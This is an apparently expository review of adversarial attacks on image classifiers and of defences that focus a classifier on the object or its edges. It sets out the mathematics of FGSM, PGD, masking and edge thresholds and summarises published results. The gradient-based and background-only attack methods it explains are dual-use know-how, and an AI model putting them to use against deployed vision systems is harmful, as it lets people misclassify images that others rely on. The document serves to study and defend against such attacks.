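# Do defences that focus image classifiers on salient features resist adversarial attack?

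## Adversarial examples and defences that direct a classifier's focus

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. An altered image typically looks the same as the original to a person, but the classifier assigns it to a different class, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such alterations for deep neural networks by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The same change often made a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the image too.

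Researchers have since proposed many defences. One family is based on the idea that a classifier should be harder to fool if its answer depends almost entirely on the object in the picture. These defences, called feature-focus defences here, make a classifier rely more on the object, its contours or selected features, and less on everything else. Some crop or blur the image, some reduce it to outlines, and others change how the network learns.

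### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, written together as θ. A colour image enters as a list of numbers *x*, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The network computes a score $S_c$ for each class *c*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

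The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. Most networks in this literature are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs.

Training requires a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss. The usual one is cross-entropy, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log P_y$, where $P_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class, *y*. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. A training algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

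The same calculation, with the weights held fixed and the pixels allowed to vary, gives the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score in the same way, using a single backward pass through the network. They pointed out that, near a given image, the score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, with the input gradient as its coefficients. Anyone who has the gradient therefore knows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to do the most damage.

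Three datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of objects in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is much harder. It has 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

### Budgets and attacks

No simple formula captures "looks the same to a person", so researchers use a distance between images as a stand-in. In the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, an altered image *x′* counts as an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong and its distance from the natural image *x* is at most ε. The difference δ = *x′* − *x* is the perturbation, and ε is the budget. Two distances dominate:

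$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by up to 8 on the original scale, or about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so changing the whole image uses no more of the budget than changing one corner.

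The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 limit restricts the overall change to the image rather than the change to each number. A common ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Within it, an attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in an image by about 2.3/255 each, or change a single number by half its range. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every number by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, so results under the two limits are not interchangeable.

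Carlini and colleagues concede that neither limit matches what a real attacker might do. They defend the convention by arguing that a classifier that fails under these narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

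$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Each pixel value moves by the full budget, up if an increase would raise the loss and down if it would lower it. The reasoning treats a score as linear, a weighted sum of *n* inputs whose weights have average magnitude *m*. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 inputs. When ε is 8/255, the combined effect equals that of moving about 4,700 typical inputs across their entire range, which explains how a change too small to see can affect the score more than a visible object does.

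A deep network is only roughly linear, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection, which returns the image to the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For ℓ∞ the projection is clipping. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 and keeps rising reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection sets it back to 128. The attack often begins from a random point inside the budget, since different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples.

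### Adversarial training

The defence against which others have to measure themselves is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues already trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, and on MNIST this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the method the form it still has:

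$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for each training image, the perturbation within the budget that most increases the network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. The choice of attack mattered because networks trained only against FGSM at larger budgets learned to resist FGSM but had no robustness to PGD.

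Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under attacks that used the network's own gradients and a budget of 8/255, it classified 56.1% of images correctly against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

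Those figures are now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as a common minimum test. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. It is still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier in the comparison, which reaches 99.5%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four ImageNet classifiers. The strongest has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack at the smaller budget of 4/255.

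Perfect robust accuracy may not be attainable at these perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and reports that people also failed to recognise many of the images this network got wrong. Some perturbations within the budget apparently change what the picture shows. The sensible benchmark for a new defence is therefore the best adversarially trained network under the same attack.

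### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may be able to send images to the classifier and see its outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* that this is often enough to train an imitation of the classifier. Perturbations that fool the imitation tend to fool the original too.

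Whether the attacker knows that a defence exists is a separate question, and a more important one for feature-focus defences. An oblivious attacker computes a perturbation against the undefended classifier and then uses it on the defended one. An adaptive attacker knows exactly how the completed defence works and designs the attack to target its weakest point. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner also tested an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows which defence is in use and how it was trained, but not its parameters.

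An attacker described as "white-box" may not know about the defence. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, presented a defence that scrambles some pixels, mostly in the background, and then smooths the image. They called their attackers white-box because these could see the classifier's weights. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the classifier and the scrambling together, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They argued that security against attackers who don't know about the defence is of no practical use, because any serious attacker would consider that one might be in place, and that many earlier schemes had already achieved it.

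The results of Mądry and colleagues show how much an oblivious test can overstate robustness. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 86.0% of images correctly under seven-step PGD perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy, slightly below its clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when the perturbations were computed on the network itself. An oblivious test also uses perturbations computed on an undefended network, so a feature-focus defence that scores 80% in such a test has not outperformed adversarial training.

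Carlini and colleagues take the stricter standard from cryptography, where designers following Kerckhoffs' principle assume that the enemy knows the system. They also favour it because some defences distort the gradients that PGD depends on, an effect known as gradient masking. PGD then fails even though adversarial examples remain within the budget, but an attacker who understands the defence can often recover usable gradients or do without them.

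### Maps of what matters in an image

Any attempt to direct a classifier's focus needs some way to say where the focus is. The most common tool is the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived for networks whose last steps are very simple. The final convolutional layer produces a set of maps $f_k(i,j)$, each recording how strongly pattern *k* is present at position (*i*, *j*). The network adds up each map over all positions and then takes a weighted sum of the totals, with weights $w_k^c$ that express how much pattern *k* counts towards class *c*. Changing the order of the two sums gives

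$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j) = \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j)$$

The map $M_c$ splits the class score exactly into contributions from each position. It is coarse, typically 14 by 14 cells stretched to the size of the image. Each class has its own map. In one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. People are likely to look at the map for the predicted class, so an attack that changes the prediction also changes which map they are likely to see. This complicates any claim that attacks move a network's attention.

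A class activation map is a kind of attention map, which shows the regions that drive a network's score for a class. An input gradient measures how a small change at each pixel would affect that score. A pixel can contribute little to the current score and still be an excellent place to attack. Simonyan and colleagues called their version of the input gradient a "class saliency map", a potentially confusing name because a saliency map, as the term is used here, does not depend on the classifier. It marks what stands out as the main object, according to a separate model or to people. Prakash and colleagues preferred activation maps for their defence, arguing that saliency models learn from human eye movements and do not always pick out the object that the label names. An edge map marks sharp changes in brightness or colour without identifying objects, so it also includes edges from shadows,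 background clutter and any sufficiently strong perturbation.

### The case for focus, and where defences impose it

Part of the appeal of feature-focus defences comes from human vision. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018), people and networks classified images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by shape, but networks leaned strongly towards texture, and a standard network classified the cat as an Indian elephant. Tiny perturbations don't fool people, so it was natural to hope that they wouldn't fool a network with a stronger shape bias either.

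The evidence for that contrast between people and networks is now weaker. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture in these images also carried colour and pieces of contour, and covered far more of the picture than the shape did. This would favour texture regardless of the network's own tendencies. Robustness also does not seem to require human-like judgement. Reznik and colleagues synthesised 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. This leaves open whether a network that classified images as people do would be robust.

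The remaining support for these defences comes from studies of attacked networks. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) reports that successful perturbations markedly change the attention map, as though the network were now relying on evidence outside the object. Prakash and colleagues averaged the perturbations from several attacks and found them spread across the image, largely regardless of where the object was. If much of the harm comes from perturbing the background, removing the background should prevent much of it. But the perturbations spread out because nothing in those attacks favoured confining them to the object. Prakash and colleagues noted that an attacker can respond to an earlier defence, which crops the image around the object, by finding a perturbation inside the crop. The object's pixels may also carry patterns that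 predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Defences intervene at different points, which affects what an adaptive attacker has to get past. The earliest is before classification, when a defence can crop, blur, mask or scramble the regions of the image that a saliency map marks as unimportant. This can leave the classifier unchanged. Other systems show a network one small window of the image at a time. The network selects the next window based on what it has processed so far, and combines the results into a label.

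A more drastic defence changes the representation that the network classifies, replacing the photograph with an edge map, a silhouette or a set of object parts. This removes texture and most of the background. Defences that modify the training loss instead change the network's weights and leave the input as it is. The 2018 attention paper adds one penalty that draws the attention map towards the object and another that grows as the map for an attacked image departs from the map for the clean one. Its method also trains on attacked images, so any gain has to be separated from the gain due to adversarial training alone.

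Finally, a defence can act inside the network by suppressing or rescaling internal features judged unhelpful. *MeanSparse* (2024) sparsifies the features of adversarially trained networks, and the CIFAR-10 model at the top of Bunzel's comparison uses it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also starts from adversarially trained networks and rescales their features. The useful measure of such an addition is the difference in robustness between the same network with and without it, under an attack that takes the addition into account.

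For all of these defences, the evidence must show whether focusing the classifier makes it more robust to an attacker who knows about the focusing.

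## What theory predicts when a classifier ignores part of an image

For a linear classifier, simple algebra shows whether ignoring part of an image helps. Most of the theory starts with linear classifiers because deep networks are roughly linear near a given image. Suppose a two-class classifier computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where each pixel value $x_i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$. The classifier is correct when the score is positive.

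### Masking a linear classifier

With a per-pixel budget ε, the strongest attack on this classifier is a single FGSM step, which lowers the score by ε|$w_i$| at each pixel:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The label flips when the second term outgrows the first. The smallest budget that achieves this, the flipping budget, is

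$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{w\cdot x}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

This ignores the fact that a black pixel cannot get any darker, which helps the defender a little.

Now suppose a defence keeps a fixed set *S* of pixels and sets the rest to zero. The attacker can no longer use the weights outside *S*, but the score also loses whatever those pixels contributed. Both sums now run over *S* alone:

$$\varepsilon^*_S = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i x_i}{\sum_{i\in S} |w_i|}$$

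Masking the background helps only if the object's ratio of score to weight is higher than the whole image's. The whole image's ratio is a weighted average of the object's and the background's, so masking helps exactly when the object's ratio is higher than the background's.

Take an image of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The object covers 2,500 of them, with weights of size 0.004, and the background covers 7,500, with weights of size 0.001. The weights have mixed signs, so most of the contributions cancel and the total score is only 0.5. The absolute weights add up to 10 on the object and 7.5 on the background. What masking does then depends on where the 0.5 comes from:

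| Pixels kept | Flipping budget if the object contributes 0.45 and the background 0.05 | Flipping budget if each contributes 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.50 / 17.5 ≈ 7.3/255 | 0.50 / 17.5 ≈ 7.3/255 |
| Object only | 0.45 / 10 ≈ 11.5/255 | 0.25 / 10 ≈ 6.4/255 |
| Background only | 0.05 / 7.5 ≈ 1.7/255 | 0.25 / 7.5 ≈ 8.5/255 |

Masking the background makes the image safe at the common perturbation budget of 8/255 when the object contributes 0.45. If the object and background contribute equally, the same mask makes the image easier to attack, and the classifier would resist an 8/255 attack only if it used the background and ignored the object.

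The result also depends on which norm limits the attacker. Under an ℓ2 budget, the largest shift is ε times the square root of the sum of squared weights. The background's many small weights add little to that sum, so removing them barely reduces the shift. Even when the object contributes 0.45, masking slightly lowers the ℓ2 budget needed to flip the prediction, from 2.29 to 2.25.

These calculations hold the weights fixed. A classifier trained from the start on masked images would learn different weights, and its ratio could be better or worse.

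### When the attacker can move the mask

Objects appear in different places, so most defences compute the mask from the image itself. Let $m_i(x)$ be 1 if the mask keeps pixel *i* and 0 if it does not. A perturbation δ then changes the score by

$$\sum_i m_i(x+\delta)\, w_i\, \delta_i \;+\; \sum_i \big[m_i(x+\delta) - m_i(x)\big]\, w_i\, x_i$$

The first sum is the same as before and cannot exceed ε times the sum of the absolute weights inside the new mask. The second sum covers pixels that enter or leave the mask, and ε does not limit it, because these pixels add or remove their whole value. In the example, darkening a white object pixel by 8/255 lowers the score by at most 0.00013, while pushing it out of the mask lowers the score by up to 0.004, about 32 times as much. An attacker who could push out 113 white pixels with positive weights, under 5% of the object, would remove the entire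 contribution of 0.45. If a neural network produces the mask, an adaptive attacker can follow that network's input gradients to try to change the mask.

Some selection rules guarantee that a small enough perturbation cannot change what they select. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) studies a filter that rewrites an image as a combination of *N* wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns, and keeps only the *K* wavelets with the largest coefficients. Let λ be the smallest coefficient kept, and let *M* be the largest sum of absolute values in any one wavelet. A perturbation can lower a kept coefficient by at most *M*ε and raise a discarded one from zero to at most *M*ε. The attacker therefore cannot change the selection as long as λ > 2*M*ε.

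Under that condition, Marzi and colleagues showed how much the filter reduces an attacker's effect. Without the filter, the effect is ε times the sum of absolute weights, which grows in proportion to *N*. The filter cuts this to about *K*/*N* of its original size if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. If the attacker does know, the effect grows no faster than *K* times a power of log *N*. Both proofs assume that the classifier's weights behave like independent random draws centred on zero, and the proof for the informed attacker also requires each pattern to cover only a small area.

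They also assume that the clean image has at most *K* non-zero coefficients. Discarding coefficients that are already zero does not lower the score, so the flipping budget cannot shrink. A background mask does not meet this sparsity assumption, because the background of a photograph is not zero and often helps to identify the object.

Marzi and colleagues tested the filter on a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens in MNIST. Without the filter, an attack with a budget of an eighth of the pixel range (about 32/255) reduced accuracy from 98.20% to 0%. With a filter that kept 2% of the coefficients, accuracy was 98.59% on clean images, 97.31% under the oblivious attack and 94.62% under an informed attack, designed with knowledge of the filter. But the informed attack assumed that the perturbation would not change which coefficients the filter kept. This assumption failed when the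 filter kept more coefficients, and the informed attack then did less damage than the oblivious one. Marzi and colleagues noted that iterative attacks would do better, so a fully adaptive attack might push accuracy below 94.62%. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained classifier for comparison.

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) extended the analysis to neural networks by treating them as linear near each image. This approximation works when the perturbation is small enough that most of the network's on-off units stay in the same state.

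### How stable an edge is

Several defences are based on edge maps, which involve a similar threshold. The simplest edge detector takes the difference between two neighbouring pixels, $d = x_i - x_j$, and marks an edge if |*d*| exceeds a threshold *t*. An attacker can shift *d* by 2ε by raising one pixel by ε and lowering the other by ε. The detector's output is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if |*d*| differs from *t* by more than 2ε.

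With a budget of 8/255 and a threshold of 26/255, the attacker can add or remove an edge wherever the difference is between 10/255 and 42/255. With the same budget and a threshold below 16/255, the attacker can draw edges in a perfectly flat area such as a clear sky.

*Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) uses the more elaborate Canny detector, which smooths a greyscale image, estimates its gradients with Sobel filters, thins the edges to their strongest points, and applies two thresholds to separate strong edges from weak ones. A Sobel filter is a weighted sum of pixels whose absolute weights add up to 8, so its output can shift by up to 8ε. A clean step in brightness of height *h* produces an output of 4*h*, so the maximum shift is again equivalent to a step of 2ε. Smoothing removes fine noise, but an attacker can make broader changes that survive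 it.

Thresholding has an advantage over a linear mask because a perturbation within the budget has no effect on values far from the threshold. But near the threshold, a change of a few levels out of 255 can turn a black pixel white. *Edge-Based Learning* illustrates this with attacked brain scans, in which the noise is almost invisible in the original image but noticeable in the edge map. How robust an edge-based classifier can be depends on how many of the edges it needs are far from the threshold.

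### Fewer inputs

A mask also reduces the number of inputs an attacker can change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear score's vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this claim for networks whose typical weights shrink as the input grows.

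A small perturbation of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient. Designers usually choose a network's starting weights so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. For a unit with *d* inputs, the weights then have a typical size of 1/√*d*, and *d* gradient values of that size add up to √*d*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the sum grows in this way for most networks without skip connections, almost regardless of their architecture. The proof applies to networks before training, and it assumes that the weights are random and independent and that each unit passes on half its inputs.

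They then tested whether the pattern holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Under PGD attacks on the networks themselves, vulnerability still grew with √*d*, although clean accuracy hardly changed. Adversarial training reduced this growth, and a large enough training budget eliminated it, but accuracy fell somewhat.

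By this rule, a mask that keeps a quarter of the pixels would halve a network's vulnerability. This estimate is optimistic because masking a photograph removes information, whereas enlarging an image by copying pixels adds none. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested images that did lose information when shrunk, using ImageNet photographs sorted into 12 broad classes. Adversarial training at the full 256 pixels a side balanced accuracy and robustness better than adversarial training on smaller versions.

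Other theorists argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. If the images of each class are spread smoothly through the space of possible images, almost every image lies close to a boundary between classes, so any defence would be futile.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using photographs reduced to a range of sizes. They found that the share of the space occupied by real image classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which makes the guarantees of failure vacuous. Yet attacks became easier at higher resolutions for every type of network they tried, including robust ones. They did not determine whether the cause was the data, the geometry or the networks. Theory therefore does not rule out a robust classifier for photographs, and it gives some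 reason to prefer smaller inputs.

### Robust and non-robust features

The linear example treats the object's contribution to the score as a single number, but an object has many features that help predict its class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that adversarial examples exist because some of the most predictive features are also very easy to reverse.

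In their definitions, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

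A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. If *f* is linear, the worst perturbation lowers its average score by ε times the sum of its absolute weights, so the feature is robust only if its average score divided by that sum exceeds ε. The masking example gave the same condition for a region instead of a single pattern.

Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust. To show that this matters, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. For one set, they recorded the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network for each training image, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until that layer gave nearly the same values. The adjusted image was given the training image's label and mostly contained the features that the robust network used. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary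 way and tested it on the original test set, using attacks computed on the new network itself. As a control, they built a second set the same way from an ordinarily trained network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
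| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images therefore produced considerable robustness, though much less than adversarial training did.

The other main experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new set looks like ordinary images with wrong labels. When the target classes were random, a network trained from scratch on this set still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test set, where chance is 10%.

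In a harder version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible object would lower its test score. The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, it scored 87.9% in the original experiment and 64.4% in the harder one. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead, the CIFAR-10 scores fell to 25.2% and 5.8%. Small perturbations made with an ordinary network evidently carry information about the target class.

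Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that this explains every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and got similar results, 62.0% and 33.4%. They then made perturbations that fooled one network but not others of the same design. Training on those gave only 11.3% and 7.8%, so such perturbations seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

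Crawford and colleagues tested whether ordinary attacks exploit features that networks share by measuring how much each successful perturbation changed the outputs of four sister networks. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful perturbations had little effect on the sister networks, but at 8/255 only 0.2% did. Attacks on ordinary networks therefore appear to work mainly through shared features at the budgets used against most defences.

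Crawford and colleagues' replication of the rebuilt training set is more discouraging for feature-focus defences. The network trained on robust features classified 42.2% of images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. Under the same attacks, which had full access to each network, an adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had already reported such a gap. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which its training images were meant to exclude. They argue that images alone do not determine which features a network learns, since robust patterns can contain fragile ones. If so, removing distracting content from an image does not ensure that a classifier will use robust features in what remains.

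A newer explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition, but activating one feature then partly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that robust accuracy fell as overlap increased in small artificial networks. When the features did not need to overlap, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any attack budget tested.

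*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much interference between features in non-robust networks as in robust ones. This account may be compatible with the one based on non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. On synthetic data, adversarial training discarded exactly the features designed to be non-robust. Removing the background might also reduce the number of features a network has to store, but the object's features could still overlap.

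### Location and robustness are different properties

Feature-focus defences select features mostly by their location in the image, but an attack's success depends on how easily it can reverse those features. A defence could keep the fur texture on an animal, which may be fragile, and discard a large area of blue sky in the background, which no small perturbation can turn green.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived what the best selection looks like in a simple model. The two classes have average images +μ and −μ, with independent, equally strong noise in every pixel. Among linear classifiers, the most robust one against an ℓ∞ attacker has weights proportional to

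$$\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max\big(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon,\; 0\big)$$

At a budget of 8/255, a pixel with an average of 5/255 gets no weight, because the attacker can more than cancel its signal. A pixel with an average of 20/255 gets a weight proportional to the remaining 12/255. The ideal classifier in this model therefore ignores the parts of the image where the signal is weak. An object mask would match that choice only if the strong pixels were all on the object.

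A robust classifier should sometimes rely more on the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a linear model with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only tend to accompany them. When the attack was limited in ℓ2 norm, adversarial training shifted weight towards the spurious features, because using more features forces the attacker to divide a limited perturbation among them. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so the shift occurred only when the spurious features varied on a larger scale than the core ones and were therefore harder to reverse.

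Moayeri and colleagues also gave CIFAR-10 images a faint tint, usually red for five of the classes and green for the other five. The tint has nothing to do with the objects, yet the more reliably it predicted the class in the training images, the more accurate the networks were under attack. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. These gains depended on the test images having the same tints, and a classifier that relies on such a cue will fail when the association breaks. They accept that the example is contrived, but it shows that a cue can be irrelevant to the object and still hard to attack.

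*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, April 2026) provides evidence of fragile features on the object itself. It reports a version of the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, including CT, X-ray, ultrasound and tissue slides, all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The experiment used random target classes and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The accuracy figures weight all classes equally.

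Networks trained only on the relabelled images did much better than chance on every set. They reached 81.62% accuracy on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%, and 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with nine classes, where chance is 11%. Most PathMNIST images are close-ups filled with tissue, so masking out the background would remove little. Many of the fragile patterns the networks learned must therefore lie in the tissue they were supposed to classify.

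Avoiding such features lowers accuracy on clean images. On PathMNIST, an ordinary network with access to all features scored 88.55% on clean images, while an adversarially trained one scored 76.08%. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, with full access to each network, the adversarially trained network scored 57.45%. Across the five datasets, such networks scored between 57% and 74% under this attack, while the ordinary networks fell to almost zero. Adversarial training also raised accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions in four of the five datasets, including from 24.89% to 45.78% on PathMNIST.

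## Where perturbations fall and how attention shifts under attack

Feature-focus defences grew out of measurements on attacked networks. Some researchers recorded where in an image a perturbation lies and which parts of it cause the misclassification. Others compared a network's attention map before and after an attack. Unless stated otherwise, the networks in these experiments had no defence.

### Splitting a perturbation between object and background

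ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, each with a hand-drawn box around the object. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used these boxes to compare the part of a perturbation inside the box with the part outside it. They attacked three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, first with L-BFGS, an optimisation method they used to search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and then with FGSM. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five.

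For each image, they computed a perturbation of the whole picture, then erased the part either outside or inside the box around the object. They scaled what remained to a range of sizes and measured accuracy. On AlexNet with L-BFGS, the object part lowered accuracy nearly as much as the whole perturbation. The background part left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. The gap was clear even for perturbations too small to see, and the pattern was the same for the other networks and for FGSM.

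Taken at face value, this counts against removing the background, because doing so removes the less harmful part of the perturbation. (The cropping defence that Luo and colleagues proposed relies mainly on a different effect, which is that a crop changes the perturbation's position and scale.)

But the experiment does not show how vulnerable the background is. Both attacks computed each pixel's change on the assumption that all the other changes would be present too. An attacker who could change only the background would compute a different perturbation, designed to cause the error on its own. L-BFGS also put most of its changes on the object rather than the background.

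Luo and colleagues themselves wrote that perturbations might simply be easier to find on the object, and that this needed checking. Their next experiment instead tested whether the class score changes linearly with the perturbation. The change was approximately linear for small perturbations, and they proposed that this holds only where the network recognises an object. Most units in these networks output zero unless their input is positive, so perturbing a region that activates few units may have little effect on the class score.

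### Attacks computed for one region

In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) used PGD to perturb only the background of nine photographs, leaving the pixels inside the object's box unchanged. Before the attack, Inception v3, an ImageNet network, classified eight of the nine correctly. Afterwards, the correct class was not among its top ten predictions for any of them, and its average confidence in that class had fallen from 0.71 to 0.0002.

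A larger test supports the result from the nine photographs. The black-box attack in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) changed only pixels outside the object's bounding box. It succeeded on 90.1%, 93.8% and 94.7% of images for three ImageNet networks, although it needed more queries than an attack on the whole image.

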